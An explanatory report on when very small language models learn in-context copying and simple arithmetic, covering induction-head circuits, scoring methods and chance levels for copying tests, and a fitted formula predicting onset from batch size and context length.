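# When very small language models begin to copy from context and do simple arithmetic, and how to tell whether the onset is abrupt

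## What a very small language model is and what is being asked of it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In this report, very small models have between about one million and a few hundred million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and train on roughly 100 to 600 million tokens. Researchers build them mainly to study learning. During training, even a model of this size may begin to copy a sequence from earlier in its text, continue a simple pattern with new words, or add two digits, and its scores on these tasks can rise steeply. The steep rise may come from a change in the network or from the way researchers measured it. Small models take little compute to train, which makes them useful for finding out which explanation is right.

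### How training works

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", Trott's example in *How a model got its weights*, the model returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next, perhaps "sugar". The penalty for a single token w is its surprisal, −log₂ P(w), and the loss is the average surprisal over many tokens. Most training code uses the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spread its probability evenly, its loss would be log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per token. The loss would fall to 1 bit per token if the model gave each correct token a probability of one half.

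The weights start at random values. The model processes a batch of text sequences, and an optimiser shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. This adjustment of the weights is called an update, or step. The number of tokens per update is the number of sequences in the batch times the number of tokens in each sequence, and it varies a great deal between studies. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) used 256 sequences of 128 tokens, or 32,768 tokens per update. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, sixteen times as many. Training on 600 million tokens therefore takes about 18,300 updates in the first set-up and about 1,140 in the second, so a phrase like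 "after 1,000 updates" is hard to interpret without the number of tokens per update.

A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which researchers can test later. Chang and colleagues kept 222 checkpoints from each run, 100 updates apart at the start and 25,000 apart by the end.

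Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the machinery in a layer works on one position at a time, and only the attention heads move information between positions. At position i a head computes a query vector q_i, and at every position j up to and including i it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The weight it places on position j is

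a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m≤i exp(q_i·k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query vector, and the head passes forward the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. The weights add up to one and never reach ahead in the text. In effect a head is a learned rule for where to read from.

Trott gives an example from Pythia-14M, the 14-million-parameter model in Pythia, a public suite of transformers. When the model processes "lamb" in a sentence such as "She liked the marinated lamb", two of the four heads in the third layer place weight on "marinated", the word that shows which kind of lamb is meant. The other two place almost none there. Heads in later layers can also use the output of heads in earlier layers, and the induction head, the component behind in-context copying, depends on this.

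### How small, and why so small

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, 55,000 times the upper end of the token budget here. Even the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a 0.9-billion-parameter network meant for phones, trained on about 5 trillion tokens, so the gap is not only due to model size. Training a very small model on a few hundred million tokens is closer to the start of such a run than to a scaled-down version of the whole run.

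Publicly released checkpoints often miss the start of training. The first one for OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes after roughly 3 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* provides an unusually large number of intermediate checkpoints, 380 across six models, but its 32-billion-parameter model has only 69 for a run of 22 trillion tokens and the later stages that follow it. Even if all 69 fell within the main run, the average gap between them would be about 320 billion tokens, some five hundred times the number used to train a very small model. Anyone who wants to study the first few hundred million tokens in detail usually has to train the model themselves.

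Training small language models has become cheap. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and that matching its benchmark score now takes three hours on one eight-GPU machine and costs about $73. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so training the smaller models discussed here should cost even less. Testing them is cheaper still. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the study behind Trott's "lamb" example, tested all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-14M and ran its models on either a 2022 Mac laptop or a GPU server.

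Very small models take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat a training run, which matters because the results of a single run can be misleading. Chang and colleagues trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times with different seeds. Michaelov and colleagues trained three kinds of network with six seeds each and saved 73 checkpoints per run. *Pico* (2025) is a ready-made framework that records detailed signals during training, and its developers supply baseline models of 11 to 570 million parameters.

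*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for studying training as well as the finished model. It treats a finished model as one snapshot of a process, and argues that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as how the finished weights produce it. An account of the process could apply to any model that the process produces. Trott makes the same argument by analogy with developmental psychology, where the order of a child's milestones is evidence about how language learning works.

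In Trott's own example, Pythia-14M's attention from "lamb" to "marinated" strengthened at about the time the model began to separate the senses of ambiguous words. Timing alone would not show that the attention heads were responsible, so Trott and a co-author disabled them at each checkpoint. Performance fell, but not to zero, and only at checkpoints after the ability had appeared. When the test sentences changed, small models' heads worked less reliably than those of larger models, as if they did something as simple as looking one word back. A finding from a 14-million-parameter model is therefore probably a decent hypothesis about larger models, but it still needs testing in them.

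### Three things to test

The abilities at issue are easiest to grasp from single items.

| Ability | Prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| In-context copying | lamp seven moss quick river lamp seven moss quick | river |
| Positional analogy | cat dog cat, sun moon | sun |
| One-digit addition | 3 + 4 = | 7 |

"River" does not usually follow "quick" in English, so a model that confidently predicts it is almost certainly using the first pass through the list. For this reason, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested for copying with repeated sequences of random tokens. Simple copying can't solve the second item. "Moon" has not occurred before, so the model can't look up what followed it last time, and the answer depends on a word's place in the pattern (first, second, first again). The answer to the sum appears nowhere in the prompt and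 has to come from the weights.

There is no strong reason to expect the three abilities to appear at the same time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) plots copying, string analogy and basic arithmetic as separate curves, though for much larger models and over hundreds of billions of training tokens.

### What a model learns first

A language model first learns which words are common. Chang and colleagues had their five models complete short passages at various checkpoints. Before training, the output was random, such as "gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta". After 100 updates, or 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 updates, or 33 million tokens, the models produced stock phrases, and 86.5% of completions contained the words "of the first". By 330 million tokens they could produce "This is a great way to make a difference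 in your life", although about one completion in nine still repeated some three-word phrase at least three times. At least in this set-up, a very small model's entire training budget covers the progress from random words to a plausible sentence.

Chang and colleagues measured this progression by comparing their models with n-gram models, which predict from counts alone. In Trott's example, a bigram model (n = 2) estimates the probability of "iguana" after "that" by dividing the number of times "that iguana" occurs in the text by the number of times "that" occurs. A unigram model ignores context and uses only each word's frequency. The similarity between the transformers' surprisals and the unigram model's peaked at around update 1,000. Their similarity to the surprisals of the bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

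The order makes sense as a way of lowering the loss. For a network that has learned nothing else, favouring "the" over "zoologist" lowers the loss most, and it needs no information from earlier positions. The timing is less certain than the order. At update 1,000 the models were already writing phrases, yet their surprisals were still closest to those predicted by word frequency alone. This is probably because the generated text came from a setting that strongly favours the most likely tokens, while the comparison with n-grams used the probabilities of a million tokens, including unlikely ones.

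Later work has confirmed this order in several architectures. Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including Mamba and RWKV networks, which have no transformer-style attention heads. During training, all of them came to resemble n-gram models of increasing length and became less like the shorter ones. Among runs that used the same data, the word probabilities of any two models correlated at 0.93 or higher from update 80 (about 42 million tokens) onwards, even across architectures. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. These results are correlational, and a network can match n-gram statistics without storing any counts, but they leave little doubt that early predictions resemble those of n-gram models.

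Two further results are consistent with this. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports on an OLMo-2 1B model retrained from scratch because the public checkpoints begin too late. The model had to say which of two things is larger or smaller on some scale. Within the first 200 updates, its answers on seven of nine such tasks depended mainly on frequency, and they still did at update 1,000. Results on the other two tasks were noisy, and the model did poorly on them even at the end of its full training. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a single direction in a model's internal vectors that encodes word frequency. Pythia models lack it at the start of training and acquire it within a few thousand updates. At Pythia's roughly 2 million tokens per update, that is several billion tokens, so this encoding may still be forming when a very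 small model's training ends.

Tests of the three abilities should rule out word frequencies and stock phrases as an alternative explanation. A model that has learned only these can write short pieces of text that look fluent and still fail every item in the table.

### Sudden change or sudden score

If the copying score stays at zero for thousands of updates and then rises to nearly perfect between two checkpoints, the network may have reorganised itself in that interval. Olsson and colleagues report a similar change early in training. Induction heads form within a narrow window, the models gain most of their ability to use earlier context at the same time, and the training loss shows a visible bump.

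A sudden jump in score can also come from how the test is scored. Suppose an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice, and the probability of the correct answer, "river", rises gradually from 1% to 30% while that of "the" stays at 25%. The model scores zero on that item until "river" passes 25%, and full marks afterwards. Researchers still dispute how many of the "emergent abilities" reported in large models are jumps of this sort.

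A smooth average loss does not rule out an abrupt onset, because it can hide sudden changes. Chang and colleagues found that the average fell steadily while the surprisal of individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, even though the runs used different starting weights and a different order of text. No particular document can explain a jump that recurs at the same stage when the order changes. They explain this by proposing that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a certain state. This seems right, though surprisal cannot be used to identify that state.

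The same study shows that a rule for dating learning can assign a date to a token that was hardly learned at all. Its rule counted a token as learned once surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value it ever reached. Among 122 tokens that were very improbable in their contexts and apparently learned very early, 96% had surprisal that never improved on chance by more than 5%.

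A sudden jump in a score may reflect a sudden change in the model or only the way the ability was measured. If the ability grows smoothly under a suitable score, its curve in small models offers some basis for predicting when larger ones will have it. According to Biderman and colleagues, laboratories already predict loss in much this way. If the network does reorganise suddenly, the flat stretch before the jump may give no warning, and Olsson and colleagues point out that undesired or dangerous behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

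## Testing for in-context copying, and the circuit that does it

In-context copying is the best understood of the three abilities, because researchers have traced it to a pair of attention heads in different layers. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context, the two heads together lead the model to predict B when A appears again, whatever tokens A and B are. A test can therefore examine these heads as well as the model's answers.

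### The two steps of the circuit

In this example, the input is "fox lid pea oak fox" and each word is one token. A head in an early layer, called the previous-token head, places nearly all its attention weight one position back. At every position, it adds the preceding token's identity to the vector, so the vector at position 2 encodes both "lid" and "preceded by fox".

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, "fox", and its key at each position encodes the preceding token, which the earlier head wrote there. The product of query and key is largest where the two tokens match.

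| Position | Token | Predecessor written by the earlier head | Matches the current token, "fox"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | none | no |
| 2 | lid | fox | yes |
| 3 | pea | lid | no |
| 4 | oak | pea | no |
| 5 | fox | oak | no |

The induction head attends to position 2 and passes forward a vector that raises the score for "lid". This raw score, called a logit, is what the model converts into a probability. Different weights control the matching and the copying, so the identity of "lid" barely affects where the head attends but determines what it passes on.

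Real heads only partly fit this description. In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones. Making the first head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of its effect on the loss. Making the induction head attend only to the first token of the text and to exact matches recovered about 65% of its effect. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, so that A B C ... A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. These rules leave perhaps a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

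Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a second route to the same behaviour, in which an earlier head finds the previous "fox" and copies its position, and the later head then attends one place to the right of it. Tracing mechanisms through the weights is much harder in large models, so they define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

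### Why copying normally takes two layers

The weight on position j depends on the query q_i and the key k_j, and a first-layer head computes k_j only from the token at position j and perhaps its position. From position 5, such a head can favour "lid" over "pea" only because of which words they are. The key for "lid" contains no information about what came before it unless an earlier layer has put that information there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a synthetic version of the task for which two attention layers with one head each are enough.

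A single layer can do the induction heads task if it is large enough. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can do it. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives the bound as hmp = Ω(n), meaning that the number of heads h times their dimension m times the numerical precision p must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. This is roughly because a single layer can't select the right token by its predecessor, so its output has to carry information about the whole sequence.

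This bound is of little use for short tests. Twelve heads of dimension 64 at 16-bit precision already give a product of 12,288, while a test is perhaps 100 tokens long. Training ordinary one-layer models gives better evidence that they don't learn to copy this way.

### The founding study

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, and processed about a million tokens per update. A second series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model.

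Their main measure was an in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later papers reverse the sign and call it the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀.

A positive value means that the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during a short period of training, then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm, so 0.4 nats is about 0.58 bits.) Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer model formed no induction heads, and its difference remained small.

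The bump in the loss came at the same point and was the only part of the curve that was not convex. A visible bump is surprising because the loss is averaged over so many tokens that an ability such as arithmetic would barely affect it. Predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* suggest that the models had begun to copy from context. They became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a repeated phrase, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model that had only become better at English probably would not make that mistake.

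The window came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, which is more than a very small model's entire training budget. But that figure is specific to that set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite onsets from 64 million tokens upwards and find that batch size and context length largely determine when the onset occurs.

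Simultaneous changes could have a common cause. The models might, for example, have learned at that moment to use one layer's output in another, which would allow induction heads and many other things besides. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

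where α is a number that the head learns and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This supplies the first step of the circuit for free. One-layer models now underwent the change, and two-layer models underwent it earlier than before.

They also did more than 50,000 tests in which they removed a single head. For each test, they ran the model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with the head's output set to zero and the saved patterns held fixed. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score.

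*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on that head at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key result bears on the second question, though changing the architecture may alter other things too.

The evidence weakens as the models grow. For small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as strong and causal. Most transformers also contain MLPs, the parts of a layer that process one position at a time. In small models with MLPs, they rate the evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium that they account for most of it, since removing a head can also disturb the MLPs that use its output. They removed no heads from the larger models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.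 With only about 15 checkpoints per training run, two separate changes can easily fall between the same two checkpoints.

Removing heads from other small models has given mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports zeroing the single strongest induction head in eight open models and comparing the damage to copying with the damage from removing 24 random heads. The effect was large in OPT-125M (9.6 standard deviations beyond the random heads) and Pythia-160M (4.3), marginal in Pythia-410M (2.1), and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. One likely reason for the weak results is that a model forms more than one induction head, as *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) notes, so the others may compensate for the missing one. Removing a group of heads partly avoids this problem.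 *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer and uses an equal number of random heads as the control.

### Copying and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. One difficulty is that "in-context learning" has two meanings. They meant the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, while many others mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains some worked examples (Greece: Athens, China: Beijing) and the model answers a new case (Egypt).

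In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the capital". To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

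Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads. Because heads' function-vector and induction scores are correlated, the experiment was repeated while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. The correction seems convincing for large models.

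It applies less clearly to very small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 and function-vector heads at around update 16,000. At about 2 million tokens per update, that is 2 billion and over 30 billion tokens. A run of a few hundred million tokens may well end before function-vector heads matter, though Pythia's timings would need checking in any other set-up.

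In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did, which fits poorly with the founding study. This may be because their models had MLPs and because they did not remove induction heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning can develop without copying. Removing heads from a finished model can't show this, so they trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair, 31.7% of the total. This took away most of the reward for copying, and accuracy on repeated random sequences ended 66% below that of the ordinary model.

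Few-shot learning developed anyway. On 34 tasks whose answers normally have to come from the weights, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some prompts happened to include the right answer among their examples. With those examples excluded, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's original score had come from copying.

In a control run that left out the same number of tokens at random, the model copied with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 updates, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one. This rules out the reduced training signal as the cause of the altered model's poor copying. The altered model kept one strong prefix-matching head, so the experiment reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The main comparison used one seed for each condition, though two further seeds showed similar trends.

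Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the token-loss difference using only positions where copying could not supply the answer, and the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared. The founding study was therefore probably right that induction heads cause the jump in its score, but that score mostly measures copying. Anyone testing a very small model should report copying and few-shot accuracy separately.

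### Four scores, and one sequence worked by hand

The standard test shows the model a block of n random tokens twice, r₁ ... r_n r₁ ... r_n. Position n + i holds the second copy of r_i, so the model should predict r_{i+1} next, reading it from position i + 1. This gives n − 1 predictions to score. Aoyama and colleagues use four measures, two of a single head and two of the whole model.

**Prefix matching** is the average attention weight that a head places on the right position:

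PM = 1/(n−1) · Σ a_{n+i, i+1}, for i = 1 to n−1.

**Contribution to the output**, or logit attribution, measures whether the head promotes the right token. Multiplying the head's output by its output matrix and by the model's final layer gives the amount c_v that it adds to the logit of each token v. Subtract the average over the vocabulary and set negative results to zero, which leaves c⁺_v. The score is the right token's share of the total for the tokens in the block:

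LA = 1/(n−1) · Σ_i [ c⁺(r_{i+1}) / Σ_{v in block} c⁺(v) ].

**Copying accuracy** is the fraction of predictions in which the right token is the model's top choice:

Acc = 1/(n−1) · Σ_i 1[top choice = r_{i+1}].

**Mean rank** is the right token's average place when the model orders its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, with 1 as the best possible value:

MR = 1/(n−1) · Σ_i rank(r_{i+1}).

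In the text "fox lid pea oak fox lid pea oak", n = 4 and there are three predictions. Suppose the head's centred contributions at position 5 are 0.5 for "fox", 3.0 for "lid", 0.5 for "pea" and −1.0 for "oak". The share of "lid" is then 3.0 / (0.5 + 3.0 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.75. The other values below are also invented.

| Current token | Right next token | Weight on the right position | Share of the head's output | Rank in the model's prediction |
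|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox (position 5) | lid | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| lid (position 6) | pea | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2 |
| pea (position 7) | oak | 0.60 | 0.45 | 6 |

Prefix matching is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70, and the contribution score is 0.60. Accuracy is 1/3, because only "lid" ranked first. The mean rank is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3. Ranks of 2, 3 and 4 would give the same mean rank but an accuracy of zero.

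This difference shows up in training. Aoyama and colleagues plotted all four scores for a 125-million-parameter model trained on batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy changed slightly later than the rest. Accuracy does not change when the correct token rises from last place, 50,257th in this vocabulary, to second. The lag is probably real, since they report that accuracy regularly trails the head scores. Its size is harder to judge because they saved checkpoints every 10 million tokens up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that.

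Accuracy sometimes doesn't show the change at all. With batches of 512 sequences, accuracy suggested that a model had failed to learn copying within a billion tokens, even though the mean rank fell sharply. The head scores also have limitations. On some synthetic data, Aoyama and colleagues found low prefix matching but high values on the other measures, and they could not explain the discrepancy.

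A head can also attend to the right position without making the token there a more likely prediction. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model of Olsson and colleagues scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. On ordinary text, it helped with translation. Of the ten strongest prefix-matching heads in the altered model of Şahin and colleagues, six suppressed the correct token.

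Some researchers nevertheless prefer prefix matching for picking out heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start as they pruned heads in order of copying score, lowest first. If nearly every head copies a little, a copying score separates them poorly. That is a fair reason to use prefix matching to find candidate heads, but showing that the model copies still requires measuring accuracy or mean rank.

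The number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. In a test with 128-token sequences, models with a purpose-built copying component had 4 such heads and ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with fewer heads copied better.

### Building the test

The test uses random tokens so that memorised phrases can't help the model. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, repeated them four times after a start-of-text token, and averaged over ten such sequences. Yin and Steinhardt used 50 tokens repeated once and averaged over 1,000 sequences. The larger sample is safer and takes little compute with a very small model.

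Olsson and colleagues left the start token out of their copying measure by mistake, and warn that some working heads get unusually low scores without it. The Redwood comment suggests this happens because an induction head often puts its attention weight on the first token when it has nothing to match. If that token is part of the test block, this default attention gets mixed up with the attention the head uses to copy.

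Each score also needs its own chance level. A head that spreads its attention evenly puts 1/i on each position when reading from position i. For a block of 50, this averages about 0.014. *Reading Without a Reader* reports a similar chance rate, 0.011, and its eight models scored far above it, between 0.869 and 0.978.

The chance level for the model's answers is less obvious, because a model can learn that words tend to recur without learning which one comes next. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over the 50 tokens that it has just processed:

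| What the model uses | Accuracy | Mean rank | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all 50,257 tokens equally likely | 0.002% | about 25,000 | 10.8 |
| The next token is one of the 50 in the block | 2% | about 25 | 3.9 |
| The token that followed last time | 100% | 1 | near 0 |

Mean rank improves a thousandfold from the first row to the second without any induction. The measure in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which subtracts the loss on the first copy from the loss on the second, has the same problem. About 6.9 nats of improvement could come from recurrence alone. This is a realistic concern because one-layer models can have heads that copy in this crude way.

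Shuffling the second copy provides a control. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a prompt whose second half is a random permutation of the first to isolate the detection of repeated tokens. A model with working induction heads should do far better on the unshuffled version than on the shuffled one, while a model in the middle row of the table would do equally well on both.

Scoring the previous-token head also helps. The score is the average attention weight that each head places one position back in ordinary text. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tracked this score over 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and found that the head formed sharply in both, between about 1 and 4 billion training tokens. If a model fails the copying test, the score indicates whether the first half of the circuit is in place.

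The test should vary both the length of the repeated block and the distance between the copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models copied less well as the distance grew, even within the context length used in training. In the standard test, a longer block also puts more distance between a token and its repeat, so the two effects are hard to separate. Inserting unrelated random tokens between the copies changes the distance without changing the block.

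Varying the distance also guards against a false positive. In the "fox lid pea oak" example, the right position is always three places back, so a head that attends three places back regardless of content would get a perfect prefix-matching score of 1.0. Some heads do attend to fixed nearby positions, but they score low if the distance changes from one sequence to the next.

### Short contexts and repeated symbols

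Very small models often have short contexts, which raise the chance level. In the worked example, spreading attention evenly gives scores of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, or 0.17 on average, more than ten times the chance level for a block of 50. Heads seldom spread their attention evenly, so individual scores can be much higher by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention patterns and found that the threshold for scoring above chance at the 1% level was 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16.

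Their models with these contexts had fairly high scores that stayed flat throughout training. Without the simulation, a reader might have concluded that the models could copy from the start, when they never learned to. When the context was too short for two copies of a 50-token block, as with 64 positions, Aoyama and colleagues shortened the block to half the context, so scores from short and long contexts are not strictly comparable.

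Repeated symbols can also make the correct answer ambiguous. In "fox lid pea fox oak", the token "fox" has two continuations, and matching only one token back does not determine which one a head should copy. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines the task by the previous occurrence, so the answer at the next "fox" would be "oak". Someone copying the whole block from the start would want "lid". Matching two or more tokens often resolves the ambiguity but requires a more complex circuit.

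Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, analysed the difference using C-RASP, a restricted programming language. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained under certain formal assumptions can solve it on inputs longer than those in training. Such a program exists for copying a string of unique tokens, but not for copying a string with repeats.

This prediction holds only partly for large pretrained models. Veitsman and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, with or without repeats. The models made errors on scrambled placeholder Latin of about 500 tokens, mostly starting at tokens that had more than one continuation in the text. A single error could start a long run of inserted text from which the model never recovered. The same models copied passages from recent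 research papers perfectly, presumably because the meaning helped. A very small model is less able to use meaning in this way, so ambiguous tokens will probably cause errors in shorter texts.

Ambiguity arises more often when the pool of symbols is small. Only about 2% of blocks of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257 contain a repeat, compared with about 86% of blocks of ten letters drawn from an alphabet of 26. A test with a small pool should therefore draw without replacement, or report accuracy separately for tokens with one continuation and tokens with several. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the model lacks an induction head or that it has one but repeated tokens give it more than one place to copy from.

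## Choosing batch size, context length and text so that copying appears within the budget

A copying test can date the onset of copying only if it happens before training stops. Whether it does depends heavily on the number of sequences in each batch and the number of tokens in each sequence. A model should begin to copy after about 50 million tokens with one ordinary choice of these settings, but another should require more than 850 million, which exceeds a very small model's whole training budget. The training text also matters, because a model gains little from copying if the same pairs of tokens seldom recur.

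### A formula for the onset

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models. They trained 29 of them on web text, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion. For each model they found the update U at which a score began its steep rise, then regressed ln U on the logarithms of the batch size B and the context length C. For the best head's prefix matching, which measures attention to the right token, the fit is

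ln U = 13.263 − 0.3689 ln B − 0.6155 ln C.

For copying accuracy, which requires the right token to be the model's top choice, it is

ln U = 16.284 − 0.5922 ln B − 0.7957 ln C.

The number of training tokens is U × B × C. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, ln B is 2.773 and ln C is 6.931. The first formula gives ln U = 13.263 − 1.023 − 4.266 = 7.974, or about 2,900 updates. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the attention score should start to rise at about 48 million tokens. The second formula gives about 9,200 updates, or 151 million tokens.

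The table adds three set-ups that other researchers have used.

| Sequences × tokens per sequence | Used by | Onset in attention | Onset in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,024 | Aoyama and colleagues | 2,900 updates, 48 million tokens | 9,200 updates, 151 million tokens |
| 256 × 128 | Chang and colleagues | 3,760 updates, 123 million tokens | 9,310 updates, 305 million tokens |
| 512 × 1,024 | Michaelov and colleagues | 810 updates, 424 million tokens | 1,180 updates, 619 million tokens |
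| 1,024 × 2,048 | Pythia | 410 updates, 857 million tokens | 450 updates, 946 million tokens |

A budget of 300 million tokens is ample in the first row and marginal for accuracy in the second. In the last two rows, training would end before either onset. Someone who used Pythia's settings for a 300-million-token run would probably find no copying and might wrongly conclude that the model was too small.

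Anyone using the formula should start from the fitted coefficients, because a February 2026 draft by Aoyama and colleagues gives the constant e^13.26 as 750,000 when it is about 574,000. Using the larger figure would put every predicted onset about 30% too late.

Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the regression for attention, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A tenfold increase in parameters could therefore bring the onset forward by about a quarter or delay it by about a third, but probably not more. Their smallest model had 50 million parameters, so applying the formula to models of 1 or 10 million is an extrapolation. It may be a smaller extrapolation than those totals suggest, because the 50-million-parameter model had only two layers, and about 39 million of its parameters were in the table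 that stores a vector for each vocabulary item.

Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each, which makes the formula's precision easier to judge. One of the three seeds was also used to fit the formula, so this is only a partial check.

| Sequences × tokens per sequence | Predicted updates | Measured updates | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 million |
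| 16 × 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 × 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 × 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

The largest error is a factor of about 1.5. This is small compared with the twentyfold range in tokens, but it means that a run planned to end just after the predicted onset could stop before copying appears. The seeds differed by less than this factor.

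The predicted point is also only the start of the rise. Yin and Steinhardt report that induction heads appear in Pythia at around update 1,000, more than twice the 410 predicted here. Part of that gap is probably because the prediction marks when the score begins to climb, while their figure marks when it is already high. The accuracy formula needs an even wider margin. It predicts an onset at 619 million tokens for batches of 512, but Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with that batch size and its accuracy barely changed within a billion tokens.

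### Why larger batches take fewer updates and more tokens

A small batch gives the optimiser a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, so some of each update is wasted. Doubling the batch reduces the noise, so the model needs fewer updates to reach the same point. If it needed exactly half as many, the total number of training tokens would stay the same.

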